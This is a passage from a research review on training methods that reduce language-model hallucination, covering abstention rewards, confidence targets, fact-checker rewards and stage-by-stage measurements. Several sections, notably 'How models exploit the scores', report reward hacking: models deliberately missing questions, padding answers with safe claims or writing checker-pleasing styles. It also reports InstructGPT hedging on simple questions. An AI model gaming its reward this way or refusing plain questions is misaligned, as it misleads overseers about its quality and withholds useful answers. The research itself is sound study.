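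Damani and others had tried some unsafe rewards without finding clear evidence that models exploited them. Tan and colleagues report that models do exploit such rewards on some practical datasets, by selectively getting particular questions wrong, and that safe rewards are harder to exploit this way. Safe rewards can still introduce a bias, because some penalize overconfidence less than underconfidence and others do the reverse. Tan and colleagues find that models tend to become overconfident with the first kind and underconfident with the second.

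### Confidence targets in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the prompt, so that the same model can guess more for one user and abstain more for another. Existing models respond poorly to such instructions. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for each wrong answer and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of the questions, and the size of the penalty made almost no difference. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time loses about 9 points per question. The models may have ignored the penalty or put their chance of being right above 99%, and either would make the instruction useless.

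Training a single model on many thresholds also failed at first. An earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a random target $p$ in each prompt and used the matching penalty, $p/(1-p)$, but the trained model behaved the same way whatever the target. In a similar experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, the model responded only weakly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mohamadi and colleagues attributed this to the limited capacity of a single model.

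He and colleagues instead trace the failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%. But in a group of six wrong answers and two abstentions, the standard deviation is also nine times as large at the 90% target, so with either target each abstention receives a credit of 1.7 and each wrong answer −0.6. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

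RLEC, the method of He and colleagues, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same group, an abstention then receives 0.75 at the 50% target and 6.75 at the 90% target. But high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. They therefore multiply all the rewards for a given target by $(1-p)^b$. This rescales gains and losses equally, so it doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They raise $b$ from 0 to 1 during training, so that the model receives a strong signal about the target at first and smaller, more stable updates later. When they kept $b$ at 1 throughout, the model did not learn to distinguish the targets.

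When He and colleagues raised the target accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which Qwen3 4B abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy, averaged over eight tests, was still about 9 points below the target.

The results vary widely by subject. He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model and measured its average shortfall, meaning how far its accuracy on attempted questions fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%:

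| Test | RLEC accuracy when it must answer | Shortfall: right-or-wrong reward | Shortfall: RLCR | Shortfall: RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.8% | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 66.6% | 3.8 points | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |
| AA-Omniscience (specialist knowledge) | 20.0% | 26.5 points | 27.0 points | 20.9 points |
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 8.3% | 37.2 points | 36.7 points | 36.8 points |

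RLEC worked well on HotpotQA, which was also one of its two sources of training questions. On SimpleQA Verified it did no better than the other methods, even though admitting ignorance would prevent the most false statements on questions like these. It abstained more often there than the model trained only on correctness, which reduced the total penalty for its errors, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong. He and colleagues suggest that errors on such tests reflect missing facts and leave less room for controlling confidence. But a model that could identify which facts it was missing could decline nearly all of these questions and meet any target.

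Neither RLEC nor RLCR is clearly better across all the tests. RLCR earned the higher overall score with the 4-billion-parameter model, and RLEC did with the larger one. RLCR needs a separate rule to turn its stated confidence into a decision, and in these tests it stated confidence only in steps of 10 points. RLEC responded to targets that differed by one percentage point.

### Whether benchmarks must change too

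Kalai and colleagues argue that new training methods will have a limited effect as long as the best-known benchmarks reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains false statements. They think adding more tests of hallucination would change little, because a model that admits uncertainty would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

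They want existing benchmarks to state the penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, as some examinations already do, including India's entrance test for engineering colleges. One model can then adapt to each penalty. When the penalty is hidden, developers have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model can be best for every penalty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests that state the penalty "open-rubric" evaluations in the later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

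However, a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in their post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. TruthRL, KARL and Reinforced Hesitation changed how often models abstain by changing only the training. The case for reforming benchmarks therefore rests on their influence over which models developers build and release. A developer may accept the two-point loss of accuracy between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, but would probably hesitate to release a mathematics model that had lost 25 points.

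Ravikumar separates benchmarks' effect on which models get released from their effect on training, which is direct only when developers also train on them, as they often do with GSM8K. He calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient. His argument for necessity draws on a theorem by Bastounis and others about idealized reasoning systems, which he accepts does not apply directly to current models. He also grants that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap without reform. "Necessary" therefore seems too strong, though removing a reward for guessing would presumably help. None of these studies tests whether changing benchmarks leads developers to train models differently.

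Some tests already penalize errors. Ravikumar cites a 2025 index by Jackson and others that deducts one point for each wrong answer. Only three of 36 models scored above zero on it, so the other 33 would have done at least as well by never answering. If the main leaderboards included such scores, developers would have a reason to improve them.

Penalties also make mistakes in the answer key affect scores more. Ravikumar cites an estimate that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors. If the key were wrong on all of these, a model that always knew the right answer would still score 93.5% under the usual rules. With a threshold of 90%, it would lose 9 points for each faulty question and average $0.935 - 0.065 \times 9 = 0.35$ points per question. Benchmark owners would have to correct their answer keys before using high thresholds.

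## Training on fact-checked preferences and rewards

Wrong answers are easy to penalise when they are short and a program can compare them with an answer key. A biography or a medical explanation has no answer key, but a fact-checker can count its false claims. Several research groups have used these counts to rank answers for DPO or to replace the reward model in reinforcement learning. Training then favours the answer with fewer false claims over the one people prefer, so a false answer no longer scores higher for sounding confident.

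### Building a preference pair from checked claims

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way to build preference pairs, which the researchers used as a comparison for their own method. The model writes eight answers to a prompt. A second model splits each answer into claims and checks them against web pages that the researchers collected beforehand. An answer's score is the percentage of its claims that pass this check. The two answers with the largest gap in scores become a pair if their lengths differ by less than 10%.

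Suppose the prompt asks for a short life of Afonso II. In one answer, eight of ten claims pass the check. In another, only five of ten pass, and one of the failures names Urraca as his mother. The answer with eight becomes the winner $y_w$, the other becomes the loser $y_l$, and DPO minimises

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

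$m$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winner and away from the loser. A pair's effect on the model's weights is proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta m)$. This factor is 0.5 at the start, when $m = 0$, and shrinks as the model learns the pair. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $m = 20$, it is 0.12.

Because the update treats each answer as a whole, it makes the winner's two false claims more likely along with its eight true ones, and makes the loser's five true claims less likely. Mask-DPO (Gu et al., 2024) reduces this problem by labelling individual sentences and masking the false ones, so the model learns mainly from correct content.

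*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian et al., 2023) ranks answers in two ways. Reference-based ranking checks each claim against a text such as Wikipedia. Confidence-based ranking scores a claim by how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked about it, so it can be used for subjects without a good reference source. Like other consistency tests, it misses errors that the model repeats every time. FLAME, whose SFT stage trains on the base model's own answers, also has a DPO stage with separate rewards for factuality and for following instructions, so the factuality reward doesn't have to measure whether an answer is useful.

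Chen and colleagues tested their version of the recipe on Qwen3-8B. Averaged over biographies and WildHalu, DPO lowered the share of unsupported claims from 61.9% to 53.4%, while SFT on the highest-scoring of the eight answers lowered it only to 60.9%. They attribute these small gains to the fixed dataset. The original model wrote all the answers, so even the best ones contain errors, and the data don't change as the model improves.

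### Correcting preferences that favour false answers

Developers already have large collections of preference pairs, but in some pairs the preferred answer is the false one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes F-DPO, which corrects these pairs before training.

Chaduvula and colleagues started with about 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public dataset with preferences from people and models. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer $h = 0$ (factual) or $h = 1$ (hallucinated), under instructions to count even vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. To get more contrasts, they had a language model insert two or three plausible errors into correct answers. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs.

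F-DPO makes two changes to ordinary DPO. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, label flipping swaps them. The loss also contains a margin:

$$L_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

After flipping, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the loser is hallucinated and 0 if both answers have the same label. The loss is ordinary DPO when $\Delta h = 0$, but when $\Delta h = 1$ the model has to increase the winner's lead much more before the pull fades. The main experiments used $\lambda = 100$. With that value and an illustrative $\beta = 0.1$, a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ and $m = 20$ still has a pull of 0.9997, compared with 0.12 under ordinary DPO.

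Chaduvula and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that score below 5 out of 10 for factuality. On test prompts from the same dataset, the rates were:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
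| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which is direct evidence that uncorrected preferences can increase hallucination. F-DPO resulted in a lower rate than ordinary DPO for every model, although Gemma 2 2B still hallucinated slightly more than before training.

The margin contributed more than the flipping. On Qwen3 8B, flipping alone reduced ordinary DPO's 30.2% to 28.0%, the margin alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%. Going by the formula, the margin probably works without flipping because $\Delta h$ is −1 in a pair that favours the false answer, which makes the loss tiny, so the pair has almost no effect on training.

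The fall from 42.4% to 8.4% is less impressive than it looks because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the test answers. A model trained on those labels may learn GPT-4o-mini's scoring biases as well as factual accuracy. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human scores on a sample, which is good but leaves room for such a bias. The scores also measured more than factual accuracy. In one published example, an answer that complied with a request to break an agency's encryption scored 1 because it promoted illegal acts, while a refusal scored 9.

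Results on other prompts are mixed. On the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, F-DPO raised Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate from 1.7% before training to 3.0%, or from about 14 answers to 24, again judged by GPT-4o-mini. The best independent evidence comes from TruthfulQA, which has an answer key. When Qwen2.5 14B had to pick the one true option, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues ran this test on only one model.

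### Using the fact-checker as the reward

In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the fact-checker scores its current errors rather than those it made before training. RLFH, a 2025 method by Xueru Wen and others, has the model break its answers into atomic claims and judge how truthful and informative they are, then turns these judgements into rewards for individual tokens. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Xilun Chen and others trained reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The reward combined VeriScore, the share of an answer's verifiable claims that evidence supports, with measures of detail and relevance.

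Chen and colleagues replace the graded score with a binary retrieval-augmented reward. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each prompt. When the model answers, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 1 if Qwen3-32B finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They train Qwen3-8B using GRPO with a KL penalty, on real user prompts that call for facts.

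They compared this reward with VeriScore alone and with a general quality score from a language model. GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, extracted and checked the claims in the long test answers, so the training checker did not grade its own pupil:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval score | Average of ten skill tests |
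|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO on fact-checked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| General quality score | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the general quality score made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting an answer's factual error raised that score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. The two factual rewards led to similar accuracy on long answers, but the graded one lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, the test of answer quality, by 12.5 points. The difference on long answers was larger for the smaller Qwen3-4B, with 37.7% unsupported claims under the all-or-nothing reward and 46.9% under the graded one.

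In biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the reduction was in unsupported claims. On PopQA, which has short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the reported rates imply that right answers fell from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3% and right ones from about 49% to 44%. The GPQA result is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the credit for a right one. When Chen and colleagues told the model to answer every question, its accuracy was slightly higher than before training, so training had not made it less able to answer the questions it declined.

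### Why all-or-nothing scoring can work better

A graded score rewards padding. If seven of an answer's ten claims are correct, it scores 0.7. Adding ten indisputable claims raises the score to 17/20, or 0.85, even though the three errors remain. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the answer scores 0 with or without the added claims. The model that Chen and colleagues trained with VeriScore showed this kind of behaviour, tending to add true but irrelevant information or fall back on broad statements.

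To find out which part of their reward mattered, they changed one feature at a time. The most informative test kept the same checker and evidence but had the checker rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 or 1. The model learned to write in styles that the checker rated highly, and its answers got worse. A score of 0 or 1 leaves less room for this because a better style can't earn partial credit. But the model still exploited VeriScore when they turned it into a pass-or-fail score with a 50% threshold, so limiting the reward to two scores isn't enough. An answer must also have no errors to pass. They show these comparisons in a graph but don't give the numbers.

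The all-or-nothing reward has its own weakness. "I don't know" earns 1, the same as a right answer, so the reward alone gives the model no reason to answer. The KL penalty gives it one by keeping it close to its starting probabilities. In the earlier example of Afonso's mother, the model started with 50% Urraca, 30% Dulce and 20% abstention, and $\beta$ was 0.5. If Dulce and abstention both earn 1 and Urraca earns 0, the optimum is 53% Dulce, 35% abstention and 12% Urraca. The ratio of right answers to abstentions stays at three to two because both receive the same multiplier. A model that can't tell Dulce from Urraca can't reach this optimum, and it can earn the reward reliably only by abstaining.

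### Giving credit within an answer

In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for faithfulness to a supplied text. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B on three datasets, then multiplied the share of answers with no unsupported claims by a measure of how much of the original model's information the answers kept. A graded reward beat an all-or-nothing one on this combined score in five of the six comparisons. On FinLLM-Eval, a set of financial questions, the two rewards made Qwen3-8B about equally faithful to the text, but it kept 51.1% of the information with the graded reward and 39.1% with the all-or-nothing one.

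One reason may be that errors in these answers are small but common. On FinLLM-Eval, only 2.8% of the tokens in an average answer were hallucinated, yet 95% of the groups of eight answers included at least one hallucinated answer. An all-or-nothing reward scores an answer with one wrong figure the same as one that is wrong throughout, and ordinary GRPO then discourages every token in the mostly correct answer, including the correct ones. The studies also differ in that the GRPO objective Li and colleagues set out has no KL penalty to restrain the model, while Chen and colleagues depended on one to keep answers informative.

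BALTO, the method of Li and colleagues, rewards or penalizes individual tokens. A checker finds the claims in an answer, compares them with the text and marks the words that make a claim false. If an answer says that revenue fell by 11.4% and the figure is the only error, the method penalizes just "11.4%". Each wrong token receives −1, and each token in a supported claim receives $N^-/N^+$, where $N^-$ and $N^+$ are the numbers of wrong and supported tokens. With 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each supported token receives 0.05, so the total is zero. An answer without errors receives no credit, so the model gains nothing by adding safe claims to it.

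The balance matters a good deal. Li and colleagues tested other ways of giving credit on FinLLM-Eval with Qwen3-8B:

| Credit for tokens | Answers with no unsupported claim | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (BALTO) | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| Wrong tokens penalized, supported ones get nothing | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Supported tokens always get +1 | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Every token of a false claim penalized | 82.4% | 46.8% |

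Rewarding every true token by a fixed amount, as RLFH does, kept the most information, but half of the answers contained an error. Using only penalties reduced the information in the answers and left them less faithful than those of the balanced version.

BALTO had the highest combined score of the trained models in all six comparisons, but Qwen3-4B without this training scored higher on two of the three datasets. On FinLLM-Eval, it scored 57.1 and the BALTO version scored 37.3, because training made the answers more faithful but removed over half of the information. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unsupported figure would do.

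### Checking the steps of a reasoning model

A reasoning model can reach a right answer through false steps, and rewarding the final answer reinforces those steps. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, using small models that answer questions from a supplied text. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model only on whether its final answers were right, its answers became more faithful to the text but its reasoning became less faithful.

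They also showed that a false step can lead to unfaithful answers later, even when the original answer was right. For cases with a right answer and a false step, they had GPT-5.2 write five new questions from each false step and kept the one that the model failed most often. The DeepSeek model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions. Keeping only the hardest of five inflates this figure, but the result still suggests that many of the false steps reflected real misreadings of the text.

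FaithRL checks whether each sentence of a model's reasoning is supported. If the final answer is right, it gives each supported sentence a reward of 1 and each unsupported one −1. If the answer is wrong, it penalizes the whole chain. When the checker finds an unsupported sentence, the model also tries again from the point just before it, which gives training a good and a bad continuation of the same beginning. On average over five tests, the share of the DeepSeek model's answers that were faithful to the text rose from 66.2% to 79.8%, compared with 77.3% for ordinary GRPO. Its accuracy rose from 44.9% to 62.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 38.7%. Among its right answers on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of reasoning sentences that were unfaithful fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Without the second attempts, average faithfulness was 67.2%, so they account for most of the gain.

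FSPO, an earlier method of this kind introduced by Junyi Li and Hwee Tou Ng in 2025, checks reasoning steps against evidence and adjusts the credit of their tokens. Three later teams reran it to compare with their own methods, and the results were uneven. When Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on FinLLM-Eval, the model kept 82% of its information with FSPO, far more than with any other reinforcement learning method, but only 59% of its answers were free of unsupported claims. Nie and colleagues found FSPO more accurate than GRPO on the DeepSeek model but less faithful. These teams may not have found FSPO's best settings, but there is little reason in their results to expect a consistent advantage.

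In the third rerun, reported in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to do without outside evidence. They located false steps in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and asked the model about the same facts separately. In about two-thirds of the wrong solutions, the model then answered correctly, so it could recall the facts but misapplied them during a long argument.

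If a model usually gets a fact right, a step that gets it wrong should conflict with the model's other attempts at the problem. Hu and colleagues therefore have the model compare each step with the other attempts in the group, and they give more credit to steps that agree with those attempts. Agreement with an attempt that reached a right answer counts four times as much as agreement with one that didn't. Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored between 0.9 and 1.7 points higher on each of three hallucination tests when trained this way than when trained with ordinary GRPO.

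### How models exploit the scores

A model can raise any of these scores by saying less. Chen and colleagues found that with a weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$), one model wrote very short answers with few errors but little information, and these scored lower on AlpacaEval. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. Their main 8-billion-parameter model stayed informative at 0.001, so developers probably have to tune the penalty for each model. For DPO, they matched the lengths of the two answers in each pair, because shorter answers often contain fewer false claims and the model would otherwise learn to write short answers.

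True but useless statements are harder to prevent. In FaithRL, the model learned to write reasoning sentences that were faithful to the text but added nothing. Nie and colleagues therefore penalized sentences that closely resembled an earlier one, increasing the penalty each time the model returned to the same point. Removing this penalty lowered average faithfulness by only 1.9 points and accuracy by only 1.2. Accuracy fell more, by 7.6 points, without a simpler penalty for repeating the same strings of words.

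The evidence may also lack the relevant fact. A checker that requires support for every claim then penalizes true claims that its pages don't mention. If the checker looks only for contradictions, as in the all-or-nothing reward, it misses invented claims that the pages don't contradict. For example, the answer "Urraca" gets the full reward if none of the ten pages names Afonso's mother. Chen and colleagues discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three pages, which makes the checks more reliable but probably removes many obscure subjects from training. They also tried a graded reward that counted only contradicted claims as errors. It was less sensitive to failed searches, but the model learned to increase its reward by writing accurate statements that were less relevant to the question.

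The checker makes mistakes even when the evidence is available. Li and colleagues compared their checker with human annotators on 90 answers. It flagged 92% of the hallucinated claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were supported. False alarms seem to be more harmful than missed hallucinations. When Li and colleagues hid 20% of the hallucinated tokens from the training signal, BALTO's combined score on FinLLM-Eval fell from 53.6 to 48.7. When they marked 20% of the supported tokens as hallucinated, it fell to 33.2. Part of that difference must come from the second test introducing many more errors, since supported tokens far outnumber hallucinated ones.

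Training for factuality can also damage unrelated skills. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of their ten skill tests dropped by more than 10%. They had to stop training with the graded reward after 1,000 steps, while training with the all-or-nothing reward usually ran for 2,000. Scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed under any method, and the main losses were in open-ended conversation. But the published scores come from the same ten tests the researchers used to decide when to stop, so they are a somewhat favourable measure of what the model retained.

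### What checking costs

F-DPO needs labels only once, before training, but online methods have to check every new answer, which can take longer than generating it. Chen and colleagues made checking two to four times as fast as with VeriScore by collecting web pages in advance and reading each answer in one pass instead of claim by claim. Checking still required four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

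Hu and colleagues' method compares the attempts with each other, which made each training step 43% to 46% longer than with ordinary GRPO. FaithRL took 29 GPU-hours on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 36 for GRPO, despite its extra checks. Its penalties on empty and repeated sentences shortened the reasoning so much that the model generated only about an eighth as many tokens as with GRPO.

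## Hallucination measured before and after each training stage

The experiments described so far mostly changed one part of training in a small model. Developers run several stages in sequence, each with its own data. Testing the same model before and after a stage is the most direct way to learn whether that stage increases or reduces hallucination overall. The two best-known early results of this kind, both from OpenAI, showed that models hallucinated less after SFT than after RLHF and that post-training made a model's confidence less reliable.

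### InstructGPT

In one of two tests of InstructGPT's truthfulness, Ouyang and colleagues had labellers check whether answers contained information that was not in a supplied text. The SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the RLHF models, although the paper shows the SFT rate only in a graph. The commenter who cited InstructGPT against Goldberg's post relied on this graph, but Goldberg's argument covers only answers from memory, so a test with a supplied text can't refute it.

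Another commenter objected that the graph pools models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. In this commenter's reading of the separate results, the SFT model hallucinated less than InstructGPT only at the largest size, and by a small margin. Ouyang and colleagues pooled the sizes because they had little data. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text together made up less than 9% of the prompts for their reward model. The reward model had 6 billion parameters regardless of the chat model's size, so it may have been too weak to detect some of the 175B model's hallucinations.

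The comparison is also not a strict before and after, because the RLHF models did not start from the SFT models in the graph. Those SFT models were trained for 16 passes through the human demonstrations. The RLHF models started from SFT models trained for two passes, with some pre-training text mixed in. The SFT models in the graph may also have written less. In a separate test of toxic language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that their SFT model was giving very short or broken answers. If its summaries were short too, it had fewer chances to hallucinate.

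The second test was TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions. Automatic judges rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The table gives the results for the 175B models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It counts every answer not judged true as false:

| Model | Ordinary prompt: false | Ordinary prompt: true but uninformative | Ordinary prompt: true and informative | Told to abstain if unsure: false | Told to abstain if unsure: true but uninformative | Told to abstain if unsure: true and informative |
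|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 3.3% | 25.1% | 56.2% | 19.6% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 48.5% | 24.4% | 27.1% | 14.8% | 64.6% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 24.5% | 0.3% | 75.2% | 5.6% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| RLHF with pre-training text mixed in (InstructGPT) | 28.8% | 2.3% | 68.9% | 39.0% | 29.5% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the SFT model gave 23 fewer false answers per 100 questions than GPT-3, but it gave nearly that many more uninformative ones. The RLHF models gave even fewer false answers and many more useful answers. With the added instruction, InstructGPT gave more false answers than without it, and more than twice as many as the SFT model. The other RLHF model gave the fewest. The change in RLHF recipe therefore mattered more here than whether a model had been through RLHF.

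TruthfulQA includes some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, which gives any other model an advantage. Ouyang and colleagues found that the improvement was only a couple of points smaller on the remaining questions. A more basic limit is that the test covers myths, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. A model may well have learned both the myth and the correction in pre-training, and post-training can teach it to prefer the correction. Teaching a model to recognize that it never learned a fact, such as who Afonso II's mother was, is harder, and neither of these tests measured that ability.

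RLHF taught InstructGPT some caution, but the model sometimes hedged on simple questions and accepted false premises. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward "epistemic humility". When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". The researchers think the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

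### GPT-4's loss of calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. OpenAI grouped the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer choices by size, then checked how often the choices in each group were correct. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards.

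Kalai and Vempala reprint the graph, as do Kalai and colleagues, and both captions describe it as before and after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's caption refers only to the pre-trained and post-trained models. If post-training included SFT, as it did for InstructGPT, we can't tell from the graph which stage caused the decline.

The RLHF model was less well calibrated than the base model, but the two scored equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. This can happen because training can change a model's confidence without changing its answers. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 60% on some set of questions and is right 60% of the time, training might raise that probability to 95% while leaving the top answer the same. The model would still be right 60% of the time but would now be badly overconfident. Under the RLHF objective with $\beta = 0.1$,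 the top answer needs a reward only about 0.25 higher than the other answers for this to happen, because $e^{0.25/0.1}$ is about 12, and multiplying the odds of 60 to 40 by 12 gives roughly 95 to 5.

An overconfident model doesn't necessarily make more false statements. In the same report, the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and the model after RLHF was much better. (OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.)

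Kalai and colleagues argue that a model that never errs must be miscalibrated, in their sense of the word. They give the example of a system that has a database of answers and a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They measure calibration by how much the pre-training loss would change if one multiplied all of a model's larger probabilities by the same factor and rescaled. Pre-training tends to make any such change that lowers the loss, so base models end up close to calibrated and, by the theorem described earlier, must make errors. Post-training can move a model away from calibration and towards fewer errors.

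Kalai and Vempala say the GPT-4 graph agrees with this prediction, but they note that it concerns multiple-choice answers, while their theory concerns the text that a model generates. The graph doesn't measure hallucination, so it supports at most half of the prediction.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that instruction tuning and RLHF generally hurt calibration even when accuracy improves, but it cites the GPT-4 report for this, and one model from 2023 is thin support for a general rule. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B for two passes with GRPO and a reward for agreeing with the user. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by only 0.006, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Despite its title, the paper is weak evidence that such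 rewards damage calibration, though the training was short and the researchers suggest repeating it with a stronger reward signal. Adjusting the probabilities after training reduced the gap by 40% to 64% in all the models they compared, so developers can correct much of a model's miscalibration without retraining it.

### OLMo 3 after each stage

Researchers can make a more direct comparison when a developer releases a copy of the model after every stage. The Allen Institute for AI did so for OLMo 3 7B, which went through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Stick to What You Know* reports how each copy performed on 500 biographies and on 500 entities from WildHalu. The numbers of unsupported claims below are approximate, calculated from the published percentages:

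| Stage | Biographies: abstentions | Biographies: supported claims | Biographies: unsupported claims | Biographies: share supported | WildHalu: abstentions | WildHalu: supported claims | WildHalu: unsupported claims | WildHalu: share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,500 | 30.7% | 7 | 6,939 | 2,000 | 77.9% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,200 | 45.7% | 25 | 7,566 | 2,300 | 76.6% |
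| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,500 | 51.8% | 29 | 7,235 | 2,000 | 78.5% |

On biographies, the two later stages, DPO and RLVR, together cut unsupported claims by more than half and slightly increased supported ones. On WildHalu, they made almost no difference overall, because DPO added about 300 unsupported claims and RLVR then removed about as many.

Most of the improvement on biographies came from the model declining to write more of them. The SFT model wrote 491 biographies with an average of 21 unsupported claims each. After DPO, the model wrote only 300, but each still had about 21 unsupported claims. Supported claims per biography rose from 9 to 17, probably in part because the model declined to write about obscure people and wrote longer answers about the rest. After RLVR, unsupported claims per biography fell to about 17, so this stage seems to have made the biographies themselves somewhat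 more accurate.

The choice of people could account for much of the 21-point rise in the supported share between OLMo's SFT and RLVR copies. In the same paper's experiments with Qwen3 4B, leaving out the people whom the Recall Rewrite model declined to write about raised ordinary SFT's supported share by 12 points, with no change in the model. Comparing OLMo's copies on the same people would show how much of the 21 points comes from a difference between the models.

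These results don't show what DPO or RLVR does in general, because each stage used different prompts and training data as well as a different algorithm. Changing the data alone can make about as much difference as RLVR did. When the researchers fine-tuned the OLMo 3 base model themselves on the small Open Assistant dataset, the supported share on biographies was 37.3%, compared with 30.7% when the model was trained on the developer's own SFT data.

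Results for the same algorithm also differ in other experiments. In the F-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO on public preference data increased hallucination in five of seven models. In the TruthRL and KARL experiments, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstentions, whereas OLMo abstained slightly more after RLVR. To isolate an algorithm's effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model with different algorithms, using the same prompts and the same judgements of which answers are good.

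The OLMo comparison also can't measure the effect of SFT, because it doesn't include the base model. In FLAME's test of Llama 2 7B, SFT made biographies slightly less accurate, but the training data contained only biographies, not a developer's full mixture of instructions.

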